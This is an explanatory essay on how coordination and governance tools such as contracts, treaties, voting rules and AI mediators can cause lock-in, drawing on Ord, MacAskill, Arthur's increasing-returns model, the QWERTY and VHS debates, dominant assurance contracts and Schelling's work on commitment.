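# Lock-in risks from coordination and governance technologies

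## What are coordination tools, and what is lock-in?

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if all cooperated. Overfishing is a familiar example. Suppose ten boats share a bay. An owner who fishes as hard as possible earns an extra £3,000 a season, but the damage to the stock costs every boat £1,000, including the owner's. The owner comes out £2,000 ahead, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten do this, each earns the extra £3,000, loses £10,000 to the damage, and ends the season £7,000 worse off than if everybody had held back. In general, the problem arises when the private gain *b* from fishing hard is larger than the harm *c* to each boat but smaller than *nc*, the total harm to all *n* boats.

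This can happen even if all the owners understand the arithmetic, which an informal promise to hold back does not change. *Resilience* (2026), a paper on how systems break down and recover, describes a very general version of the pattern, in which a planner sets up a system to perform well, but the good state turns out to be unstable, while the state that lasts performs poorly and resists change. In the bay, the good but unstable state is plenty of fish with modest catches, and the lasting state is a bay with no fish.

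A coordination tool is any legal, social or technical device that helps a group find, make, monitor or enforce a joint arrangement. Examples include contracts, treaties, constitutions, voting systems, software that carries out agreements automatically, and AI systems that mediate between negotiators. These tools can help a good arrangement last, but they stabilize whatever the group agreed on, good or bad. A mechanism that stops members from defecting can also stop them from changing course, or help a few of them hold power over the rest.

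### Four jobs

The owners in the bay need four things done, and few tools do all of them.

The boat owners have to reach an agreement, which is hard because their boats differ in size and no owner wants to reveal how small a quota he would accept. They have to make it binding, perhaps by a contract or a deposit that each owner forfeits if he overfishes. Somebody has to check compliance by counting the catch on the quay. Somebody also has to punish breaches and settle disputes, because an owner will eventually claim that the scales were wrong.

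*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes AI versions of each. Mediators would talk to each party in private and then propose terms. An auditor would read one side's confidential records, report to the other side only on questions that both had agreed beforehand, and delete the data. Automated arbitrators would settle disputes and could release money from escrow, a deposit that a third party holds until the sides have met their terms.

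Coordination tools do different jobs, and these carry different risks. A mediator that only proposes terms binds nobody. The risk of lock-in comes mostly from commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible, and from whoever checks compliance and punishes violations.

Even a modest agreement can lead to lock-in. Suppose the owners divide the quota according to what each boat landed in the first year, and one boat spent that year in dry dock. Its owner will have a small share for as long as the agreement runs. This is path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on earlier events and the order in which they happened. If the owners with the largest shares then add a clause that nobody may alter the shares without their consent, that is entrenchment, the deliberate protection of a rule, a value or a holder of power against later change.

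Collective steering, which differs from both, is a group's deliberate, farsighted influence over its large-scale, long-term direction. The owners would be steering if they worked out what sort of fishery their grandchildren should inherit and then brought it about. They might need some entrenchment to do this, such as a closed season that they would not drop because of a single bad year.

### What counts as lock-in

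The term "lock-in" has an older meaning in the study of technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses it in that sense, to mean strong path dependence, where so many people use a technology that changing paths becomes extremely difficult. A common cause is increasing returns, where each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next. The paper gives the example of nuclear weapons, which have permanently changed warfare because the world now knows how to use them.

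Writers on humanity's long-term future adopted the word and applied it to higher stakes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. He is concerned with catastrophes in which humanity could lose its potential by getting stuck in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. His definition covers states that have no way out. It clearly fits extinction, since nobody would remain to reverse it, but it is less clear how it applies when the only obstacle to change is somebody's refusal.

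*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) considers Ord's wording and decides against it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper mainly argues that AGI would make extremely long-lived institutions feasible.) "Impossible to change" has to mean impossible for someone, so the definition must specify the relevant actors and their options. This becomes awkward once people can create agents that are averse to certain changes. For example, an AI system might guard a constitution and have the power to amend it, but its builders might have given it a fixed dislike of amendments. It is hard to say whether amendment is then impossible or just will never happen.

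A feature of the long-run future can be said to lock in at a particular time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five forms of world government each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run, and that after a treaty one has a 96% chance and the others have 1% each. The treaty was a lock-in event, even if someone still has the power to undo it. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as chance.

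This definition is broader than Ord's. It includes, for example, a future in which many independent groups set off into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The absence of coordination is then locked in, so lock-in can come from too little coordination as well as too much.

The definition also groups together two very different societies, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. One has rashly frozen a single person's current idea of a good society. The other has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The definition does not separate them because both have a predictable future, yet the difference between them is close to the only one that matters when judging a constitution or a treaty.

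In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that the central cases of lock-in should include rulers who shape society in a certain way and go on doing so indefinitely. These rulers could change their views and alter the society, but they won't. The term "lock-in" fits such cases poorly because it suggests a state that society cannot escape.

One could try to include them by calling any state locked in if it will very probably persist. MacAskill finds this unsatisfactory too, because it depends on what counts as the same state. A loose reading includes things that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The definition also leaves out turning points whose results keep changing. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation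 of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Which of them won could still matter in the very long run, even if the winner's system of government changed a great deal over the following centuries.

MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, though he still has doubts about the word "lock-in". There is no clear line between "notable" uncertainty and the ordinary kind, so lock-in on that definition is a large amount of predictable path dependence. He looks for an effect that could easily not have occurred, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good the future will be. This excludes permanent changes that were coming anyway and those whose value nobody can foresee. These criteria don't consider consent, so a persistent effect counts whether the people living with it are content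 or desperate.

The definition by uncertainty is still the most useful of these for contracts, treaties and constitutions, provided that it also covers shorter periods. Lock-in is then an event or process after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. "The long run" can be the few decades for which a treaty matters or the millions of years that interest Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees and is not bad by definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from locking in later.

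### Who wants the bad world?

If lock-in can be good or bad, it matters how the bad kind arises. Ord classifies unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want to live in them.

In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the situation they are in, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for people to coordinate on a way out. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), imagined an extreme case, a society with two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Refusing to join in a killing breaks the second rule and is also punished by death, so everyone complies even though everyone hates it. The citizens enforce the rules perfectly but have no way to agree to stop. If a secret ballot showed them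 that everyone wanted to stop, and set a time for it, nobody would be left to punish them. Better coordination is the remedy here, as it is for the fishing fleet.

In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the world it wants on everyone else. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example, and North Korea is arguably a local one. Ord described to the Los Angeles Review of Books "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that had risen to global power. He thought current trends would not have to shift much to make this technically possible.

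Rulers have a coordination problem of their own, because they depend on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might desert or join a coup. A system that checks compliance and punishes breaches will hold together a security service as well as it does a fishing fleet. Forethought lists coup plots, price-setting and crime rings among the things that confidential coordination technology could enable. It adds that small cliques with clear interests can often identify and act on what they share more easily than scattered individuals can. But the general public has the most to gain from an easier way to organise, so the effect on a regime depends a good deal on who gets the tools.

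A desired dystopia is harder to picture, because most of the people in it approve of it. They are mistaken, because their world falls far short of what they could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a case in which people hand over more and more of life to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. The result is a rich and complex society containing nobody whose welfare matters, even if its inhabitants insist that all is well.

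Coordination can make this sort of error worse. It helps a group get more of what it wants, sooner and more uniformly. If the group wants the wrong thing, its best chance of finding out is from dissenters and from rival experiments nearby, and uniformity leaves fewer of both. MacAskill makes the related point that moral progress often depends on open debate, while a dictator need never encounter an opposing view. A very successful agreement could leave a whole society in the same position without a dictator. This is only a possibility, since good facilitation might equally bring out neglected objections. Still, a tool that helps people escape an undesired dystopia could, in other hands or with other aims, help build an enforced or desired one.

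### A working test

How long an arrangement has lasted is therefore a poor guide to whether anything is wrong with it. It is more informative to ask whether its members still endorse it, and whether they could change it together if they did not. If both are true, the arrangement is lasting cooperation, even if it is centuries old. If members no longer endorse it and have no means of changing it, it persists because nobody can end it. An intermediate case is an arrangement that members endorse today but could not change later. It does no harm yet, but it could become harmful if they change their minds.

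The test requires only a revision rule, a procedure by which the members can change the arrangement together. It does not require exit, the ability of one member to leave without the others' consent. If any boat in the bay could freely drop out of the quota, overfishing would return within a season. The quota can bind each owner and still meet the test if the owners can rewrite it together at a yearly meeting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach a similar view about much larger institutions. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, though building one might take some of the same procedures as locking in more specific values.

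The second question asks about the members as a body, so it also covers a ruler who could reform the country but won't. If only he has the power to reform it, the members don't, and the arrangement fails the question. People can still disagree about who counts as a member. The owners signed the quota agreement, but their crews also live under it, as will whoever inherits the boats.

MacAskill describes a harder case. He expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse the regime, because the regime would have designed them to. It could even let them vote, knowing the result in advance. Such a society would seem to pass on both counts. One can fault it only by asking how people came to endorse the regime and whether they could ever have come to think otherwise.

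## How do societies get stuck without anyone intending it?

People can get stuck with something that nobody agreed to or planned. Economists have studied this mostly in technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them.

The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations of Arthur's article and credits it with drawing attention to how common positive feedback is in the economy.

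### Arthur's model

In the article's simplest example, people arrive one after another and choose between technologies A and B. How much each person benefits depends on how many earlier arrivals chose the same technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of this literature, chose this example to argue with in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
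|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person takes A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. After ten people have done this, A is worth 11 to the next person, while B is still worth 4 because nobody has tried it, so everyone takes A. Yet with 30 adopters each, the two would be worth the same, and with more adopters B would be worth far more. If each figure in the table holds for the next ten people, the first hundred adopters of A get 1,450 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have got 1,750. But the first thirty would have done worse with B, and none of them had a reason to make that sacrifice for people who came later.

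In this example, A wins whatever order people arrive in, so luck plays no part. Luck matters when people want different things. Arthur (1983) works through a case with two groups in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article. Suppose that hill farmers and valley farmers, equal in number, choose between two makes of tractor. A hill farmer values make A at 10 and make B at 8, while a valley farmer values A at 8 and B at 10. Each tractor already sold adds 0.1 to the value of its make, perhaps because mechanics get to know it. Farmers must replace a tractor as soon as it breaks down. Nobody knows the order in which the tractors will break down, so the next buyer is equally likely to come from either group.

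At first, hill farmers buy tractors of make A and valley farmers buy make B, so each sale raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by coin toss. But when *a* tractors of make A and *b* of make B are in use, a valley farmer gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B, so he prefers A once *a* − *b* is greater than 20. Hill farmers already preferred A, so from then on every buyer chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

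In a coin-toss process like this, one make's lead will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, so one make is bound to take over. The threshold is a group's initial preference divided by the value that each sale adds, here 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. A make therefore needs a lead of 21, which takes 441 sales on average (21 times 21), and each make has an even chance. If hill farmers got only 7 from B, B would need a lead of more than 30 to win them over, and A would win about 60% of the time. An observer who knew every farmer's preferences could work out these odds but could not say which make would win, because that might depend on chance events such as several old tractors breaking down in the valley one spring.

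This is a lock-in event in the sense defined earlier. Two outcomes are equally likely at the start, but once one make gets 21 ahead, only one is still possible. This is not obviously a loss, though, since hill farmers are glad that everyone ended up with A, while valley farmers would have preferred B.

The outcome has lost its flexibility. Suppose the government pays farmers a subsidy worth 1 to buy make B. If it starts when A is already 100 ahead, a valley farmer still gets 7 more from A, so the subsidy has no effect. If the government had paid the same subsidy from the first sale, B's chance of winning would have been about three in four.

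If each sale instead lowers a make's value, for instance because parts become scarce, the popular make loses its appeal and buyers turn to whichever one is behind. The lead never gets far past 20 in either direction, and the market ends up split about evenly. In Arthur's model, the order in which farmers buy affects the outcome only when returns increase.

The model simplifies by assuming that nobody can wait, that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and that buyers look only at past sales. Arthur notes that the two technologies can sometimes share the market if the improvements eventually run out. He also points out that a standard, such as a keyboard layout, differs from a machine that gets better with use because its value to a buyer depends on who will use it later. Beliefs about which standard will prevail can therefore come true even if they had almost no basis at first.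 *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of unintended lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his machine's type bars jammed, and he rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory then made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout that employers had, and other manufacturers copied it.

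The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of lock-in with "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985). He argued that a layout August Dvorak devised in the 1930s was far better, but that few typists learned it because Dvorak machines were hard to find, and the machines were hard to find because few typists had learned it. He repeated a claim that the cost of retraining a typist was recovered within ten days. If that was right, typists had been wasting time for half a century. David blamed decentralised decisions, which had led people to adopt the wrong system too early and then kept them using it.

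Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the evidence and found almost none that QWERTY was inferior. Much of the case for Dvorak rested on a 1944 US Navy test. Fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak layout, took an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed, and then exceeded it. But *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, an article covering both sides of the dispute, reports that Dvorak apparently oversaw the research in some capacity. People who retrain on any layout tend to get faster, so the improvement means little unless a comparable group gets the same amount of practice on QWERTY.

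In the mid-1950s, Earle Strong ran a properly controlled study for the US General Services Administration and found no advantage for the Dvorak keyboard. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on MIT's website, accepts his result and calls the Navy experiments biased at best and fabricated at worst. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis had an agenda too and left out inconvenient facts about Strong.

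These studies are old and small, and the neutrality of the people who ran them is disputed. They do not prove that QWERTY is as good as any other layout. But David's argument requires that typists were missing out on a layout already known to be much better, and the Navy test is weak evidence for that.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think stories like this persuaded economists because economists confused three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish the claims using the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won.

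Suppose that the VHS and Beta video formats were equally good and that chance favoured VHS. An early accident then had a lasting effect, but nobody lost anything by it. This is first-degree path dependence. In second-degree path dependence, Beta would have turned out better, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice, though it was sensible when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is an error that people could have avoided or could still correct. Somebody knew or could have found out that Beta was better, and there was a feasible way to get to it, but the market still went to VHS.

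They accept that the first two are everywhere, since everybody inherits a language, laws, buildings and grudges. But only the third would show that markets make mistakes worth correcting, and they had not seen a convincing case of it. Even the video recorders are not one. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975 with a recording time of one hour. The VHS machines that RCA began selling in America in the summer of 1977 could record for four. VHS was outselling Beta there within months and by more than two to one in mid-1979, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Of four magazine reviews of picture quality, two favoured VHS, one favoured Beta and one found no difference. Beta therefore lost its two-year head start to a rival that did what buyers wanted. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an account of the model for people who build computer simulations,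 nonetheless gives both QWERTY and VHS as cases where the inferior technology won.

Liebowitz and Margolis also explain why such errors should be rare. Imagine that the table above describes firms choosing between two towns, where firms do better with more neighbours. Whoever owns the land in town B can see that it will be valuable once the town is full. She can offer the first firms low rents, or pay them to come, and recover the money from those that arrive later. If a hundred firms are expected, the landowner in A could spend at most 1,450 on such inducements, while she could spend up to 1,750 and outbid him. (Liebowitz and Margolis put her limit at 2,090, but adding up the table as they did for A gives 1,750.) A patent can give its owner the same incentive to promote a technology. Someone who knows of a better option can often buy a stake in it, and then has a reason to get everybody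 to choose it.

This is a good argument about things that somebody can own. It is a weaker argument that lock-in is harmless, because of how they define a feasible alternative. If moving to a better format would require discovering every possible buyer's plans, and this would cost more than the move was worth, they conclude that there was no feasible alternative and therefore no error. By this definition, almost any lasting arrangement could count as efficient. Whether lock-in counts as an error also depends on the coordination tools people have. If it became cheap to find out what a million users would prefer and to get them to move on the same day, they could remedy a loss that had been unavoidable.

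Experiments have not settled whether people get stuck with inferior technologies. In a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, people choosing between rival options did not get stuck with the worse one. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded from this that David's theory "probably should be laid to rest". But Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment had no increasing returns in David's sense. In Arthur's model, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and if this doesn't happen in the laboratory, there is no reason to expect the subjects to get stuck.

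In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David argues that the critics have misjudged what path dependence implies for policy, and that the real implications are subtler and usually quite different. He playfully suggests that economists resist the idea because of their own sunk costs in learning to think another way.

Both sides of the dispute accept that early events can have lasting effects, and nobody has refuted Arthur's mathematics, which show that a group of sensible people can end up with the worse of two options. An option's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it is the best available. Whether a group has ended up with the worse option in a particular case is a question of fact, and the evidence from the most famous case doesn't show that one did.

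### Politics has no landlord

The argument about towns depends on there being an owner who profits from the better outcome. Nobody owns an electoral system or a constitution, so a citizen who sees a better one cannot buy shares in it. This is one reason political scientists took up increasing returns just as some economists were beginning to doubt the examples.

Paul Pierson argued in "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000) that people and organisations adapt to the institutions they have, so reversing a decision becomes harder over time, and eventually harder than carrying on. He added a kind of feedback that Arthur's farmers do not have. A group that holds political authority can change the rules in its own favour, which gives it more authority to change them again.

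Suppose the owners of a fishing fleet vote on each year's quotas, with votes in proportion to catch. A few owners who start with 52% of the votes, perhaps because of one good season, can award themselves 55% of next year's catch. That gives them 55% of the votes, and their share can keep growing. Each vote is deliberate, but nobody needs to have planned at the start for these owners to control the fishery. Drift and entrenchment are hard to separate here, because the owners who benefit will eventually notice and have a strong incentive to help the process along.

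The sociologist James Mahoney, also writing in 2000, complained that many scholars used "path dependence" to mean little more than that the past influences the future. He wanted to reserve the term for cases in which a chance event that earlier conditions do not explain sets off a chain of events that follows almost inevitably. In a self-reinforcing sequence, each step makes a further step in the same direction more likely, as with the tractors and the quota votes. In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, and the chain may change direction several times. For example, the owners' committee revokes one man's licence, his crew blockades the harbour, and the government responds by taking over the fishery, which the crew did not want.

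How a society got stuck affects how people can undo the result. The owners could stop the drift in quota votes by giving each boat one vote, which would break the link between catch and power. The reactive case has no such link to break. The blockade ended long ago, and something else probably keeps the government in charge now, such as a ministry with staff and a budget.

Gregory Unruh's idea of carbon lock-in, from the same year, describes many of these feedbacks operating together. He attributed societies' continued dependence on fossil fuels to "interlocking technological, institutional and social forces". Petrol cars need roads and filling stations. Once these exist, people move to suburbs they can only reach by car, and then vote for more roads. Banks lend more readily to familiar kinds of business, and engineers train for the industries that are hiring. In Arthur's model, a large enough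 subsidy to the losing technology would reverse the outcome. In this case, a cheaper or cleaner engine might not be enough, because the laws, suburbs and careers that grew up around the old one would still be in place.

### What the disciplines disagree about

*Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) reviews how eight fields have used these ideas. Economists have mostly studied technologies and firms. Sociologists study habit and culture, which can keep consumers doing something inefficient even when no machine or standard requires it. Political scientists concentrate on critical junctures, such as a war or the fall of a government, when a decision can set institutions on a course that later becomes very hard to leave. Development economists and others who study poverty write about traps, in which a household with too few assets cannot get the credit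 or knowledge needed to acquire more.

In agrarian studies, somebody usually profits from lock-in. Suppose a farmer has to borrow from the merchant who buys his crop, and the merchant sets both the interest and the price. The farmer is stuck, and the merchant profits from it. Goldstein and colleagues classify this as elite capture, meaning that people who benefit from present arrangements have the power to maintain them. They find it in several of the fields they review, including energy. This usefully corrects Arthur's model, in which no one is trying to keep anyone else in place.

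Their review also covers criticisms of the concept. It is often unclear whether a writer is using "lock-in" as a theory to explain why something persists or only as a description of its persistence. The word can also make a situation look more hopeless than it is. Haarstad and Wanvik, whom they cite, warn that treating oil dependence as inevitable repeats a story that the oil industry has carefully built up. And calling an outcome "suboptimal" raises the question of who decides. The answer can depend on scale, since the same dam might lock a region into a good electricity supply and a village into poverty.

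David feared that a hasty reader would take "lock-in" to mean that the early events had made the final state stable. In the tractor example, the breakdowns one spring decide which make wins, but farmers stick with it 30 years later because a tractor that nobody else owns is hard to get repaired. A historian could therefore fully explain how a society got stuck without explaining how it might get out.

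### Nobody gains by switching alone

Someone deciding whether to switch technologies faces the current payoffs, and these can keep everyone on the worse one. Take the figures in Arthur's table again, but suppose everyone's payoff depends on how many people are using the same technology now, as with a keyboard or a telephone network. If a hundred people all use A, they get 20 each. If they all used B, they would get 34 each, but a person who moves to B alone gets about 4. Even if everyone knows this, each person does best by staying with A as long as the others do.

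If each consumer prefers VHS only because everyone else has it, and a feasible arrangement could move them all to something better, then they have a coordination problem. Liebowitz and Margolis allow that this would be third-degree path dependence.

This problem is easier than overfishing, at least once people have moved. An owner in the bay always gains by breaking the quota, so the agreement needs inspectors and penalties for as long as it lasts. Someone who went back to A after the other 99 had moved to B would drop from 34 to about 10, so the new arrangement needs no enforcement. Once 40 people are using B, both technologies are worth 16, and after that the rest gain by switching. Getting the first 40 to move is hard because each of them would lose heavily if the others didn't.

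Switching gets harder when people disagree about what to switch to, as the hill and valley farmers do, or when someone, like the merchant, would lose from the change. In the pure case, though, nobody defends the old standard and no rule protects it. It persists after everyone has stopped wanting it because users have no rule for revising it. A contract in which each user promises to switch once enough others have signed could provide such a rule, but it would also bind them.

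## How can a tool that frees a group also bind it?

The hundred users who are stuck with technology A could escape through an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Suppose each user promises to switch to B on 1 March, provided that at least 60 people have signed by then. Nobody can lose by signing. If only 30 sign, nobody has to move, and everyone still gets 20. If 60 sign, they move together and get 22 each from B. The 40 who stayed with A drop to 14 and will soon follow, and once everybody has moved, they all get 34.

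### Paying people to pledge

A pledge like this is weaker when people can benefit without contributing. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) imagines a town that will flood unless the residents build a dike. A resident who works alone wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Residents might therefore stay at home because they fear the work will fail, or because they expect the others to finish it without them. A mayor can deal with the fear by promising that work will start only if enough volunteers turn up, but each resident would still gain more by letting the others build.

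The mayor could instead start work only if every resident agrees. Nobody can then get the dike without helping, but a single refusal stops the project, and a resident who expects someone to refuse has no reason to go to the town hall. With 25 residents, there are more than 33 million combinations of choices in which no resident could gain by changing only their own choice, and the dike is built in only one of them.

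Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who pledged if the pledge drive fails. An entrepreneur offers a contract to *N* people. If at least *K* accept, each accepter pays her *S*, and she supplies all *N* with something worth *V* to each. If fewer than *K* accept, she pays each accepter a bonus *F*. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which the good is worth $100 to each person and costs each $80. Suppose the bonus is $5 and the contract succeeds only if everyone signs. Refusing then earns nothing, while signing earns $5 if somebody else refuses and $20 if everybody else signs. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Since everyone signs, the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. Tabarrok likens this to a guarantee of bank deposits, which prevents the run that would make the guarantee expensive.

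Signing is dominant only if the contract needs every signature, or if the entrepreneur can keep non-signers out, as she could with a toll bridge. Otherwise, someone who is sure *K* others will sign does better by refusing. The model also assumes a court will make the entrepreneur pay, and that she knows how much people value the good.

The last assumption matters a great deal. Tabarrok also considers the case where each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and only that person knows it. The entrepreneur then does best by requiring signatures from about half the group, and the contract succeeds about half the time. People will pay for a shared good only to the extent that their own signature might decide whether they get it, so her expected takings depend on the chance that exactly *K* people sign. By his formula, she can expect to collect about 2 from 100 people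 (0.5 × 50 × 0.08), before paying for the good, which is worth about 50 to them in total. With 10,000 people, she can expect to collect about 20 for a good worth about 5,000.

*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money in most realistic conditions, mainly because of this kind of uncertainty, though it suggests that AGI might do better by predicting what people value. The contracts may still work well for smaller groups whose members know roughly what each of them wants. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested them in a 2017 experiment and, according to Cato Unbound, found that they increased the supply of public goods.

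### Ten members and a fine

The users who switched to B needed no contract afterwards, but a group that faces a collective action problem continues to need one, because its members will be tempted every year to stop contributing.

In a hypothetical club of ten, each member can pay 3 a year, and each payment gives every member, including the payer, a benefit worth 1. If all ten pay, each gets 10 and nets 7. If only one member stops paying, he saves 3 and loses 1, for a gain of 2. The members therefore sign a contract that fines a member 4 for each year he does not pay and takes effect only if all ten sign. The fines go to a charity, so no member profits from them. Some years later, conditions change and each payment gives every member only 0.2.

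| Yearly result for one member | Each payment gives everyone 1 | Each payment gives everyone 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pay | 7 | −1 |
| He stops alone, with no fine | 9 | 1.8 |
| He stops alone and pays the fine | 5 | −2.2 |
| All ten stop, and the contract still applies | −4 | −4 |
| All ten end the contract | 0 | 0 |

A member who stopped paying alone would now gain 2.8 but be fined 4, so he keeps paying. The same is true however many others have stopped, since each payment always costs him 3 and returns him 0.2. All ten therefore pay 3 a year for a benefit of 2, and each wishes the arrangement would end.

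A smaller fine could have made the bad years worse. A fine of 2.5 would have been enough in the good years, when a member gained only 2 by stopping. But in the bad years each member would gain 0.3 by stopping and paying the fine, so all ten would do it, and each would lose 2.5 a year instead of 1. The members need a way to cancel the contract and the fine together, and whether they have one depends on the revision rule.

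Suppose first that cancelling requires all ten signatures. The treasurer earns a commission of 2 a year from a supplier for as long as the contract runs. She nets 1 a year while the others lose 1 each, so she becomes a holdout, a member who blocks a change that the others want because the rules require her consent. Ending the contract would save the other nine members a total of 9 a year and cost her only 1, so they could buy her out with any yearly payment between 1 and 9 and everyone would be better off. But she can insist on 8, and once the others see that refusing is profitable, some of them may also raise objections in order to be paid.

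If seven votes out of ten are enough, the nine outvote her and everyone goes to 0. It would take four members with commissions to block the change. The drawback is that in good years, seven members could vote to impose a levy on the other three. A member of the minority gets 7 if he stays and there is no levy, and 5 after the fine if he leaves, so the seven can take almost 2 from each of the three before anyone leaves. With a fine of 10, leaving would give him −1, so they could take almost 8 from each, which would make the minority worse off than if the club had never existed.

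A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it, so those who want to keep the arrangement have to persuade the others. Suppose the contract runs for five years and all ten members must sign to renew it. If the benefits fall after two years, the members lose 1 a year for the remaining three, and then the contract lapses unless the treasurer can persuade the other nine to renew at a loss. In the good years, though, any member can threaten not to renew unless the others pay him. He may be bluffing, since he would lose 7 a year by carrying out the threat. Requiring only seven votes for renewal would remove that veto, but it would leave the three in the minority exposed to the majority again.

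The fine blocks exit by one member, which all ten wanted when they signed, while a unanimity rule can block revision even when nine of them want it. The danger that members would cheat if they could leave freely is a good reason for the fine, but not for the treasurer's veto. A separate reason to make revision slow is that a builder who had borrowed money on the strength of the contract would be taking a large risk if the members could cancel it at any meeting. A constitution's amendment rule or a treaty's withdrawal clause also has to settle how easily one member can leave and how easily the group can change the terms, and it can easily get one right and the other wrong.

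### Why bind yourself at all?

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why restricting one's own choices can be rational even for someone with no weakness of will: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, and the seller can see this, so she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

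The treasurer could use the same trick by promising to pay a friend a large sum if she ever settles for less than 8. If the nine have meanwhile bound themselves never to pay more than 2, no deal is possible, even though many deals would have suited everyone.

Schelling also noticed a weakness in the buyer's bet. The third party gets nothing if the sale falls through, so the seller can offer him a small sum to release the buyer. A contract like this only shifts the negotiation to the third party, and if everyone with a stake in the contract can negotiate together, they can undo it. It holds when the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

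The club's contract is a set of promises that its members made to one another. As Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, someone who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. If all ten members agree, they can therefore cancel an ordinary contract, even one that says it is permanent. They lose that power if they give control of the fines to a person or system that will ignore their requests.

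That lecture is mostly about individuals who want to restrain themselves. Schelling describes Captain Ahab, in an old film of *Moby Dick*, begging the ship's blacksmith not to cauterise the stump of his leg while three sailors hold him down. Everyone, probably including Ahab later, thinks the sailors were right. In a milder case, a man who knows he will stay up for the late film asks for a hotel room without a television. Such people behave as if two selves took turns in command, and one wanted to restrain the other.

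Schelling thought that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, but he could not decide whether the law should enforce a vow. The wrong self might make the vow first, and a man who has arranged to forfeit money if caught smoking may later learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. Schelling worried most that people can be pushed into "voluntary" vows. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother on welfare, convicted of fraud, if she agreed to be sterilised.

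He asks whether anyone can design a way out of a commitment that was built to be irreversible. He gives no general answer, but notes that legislatures guard against haste by requiring two readings of a bill or a gap between announcing a step and taking it. The delay gives a strong but brief impulse time to pass.

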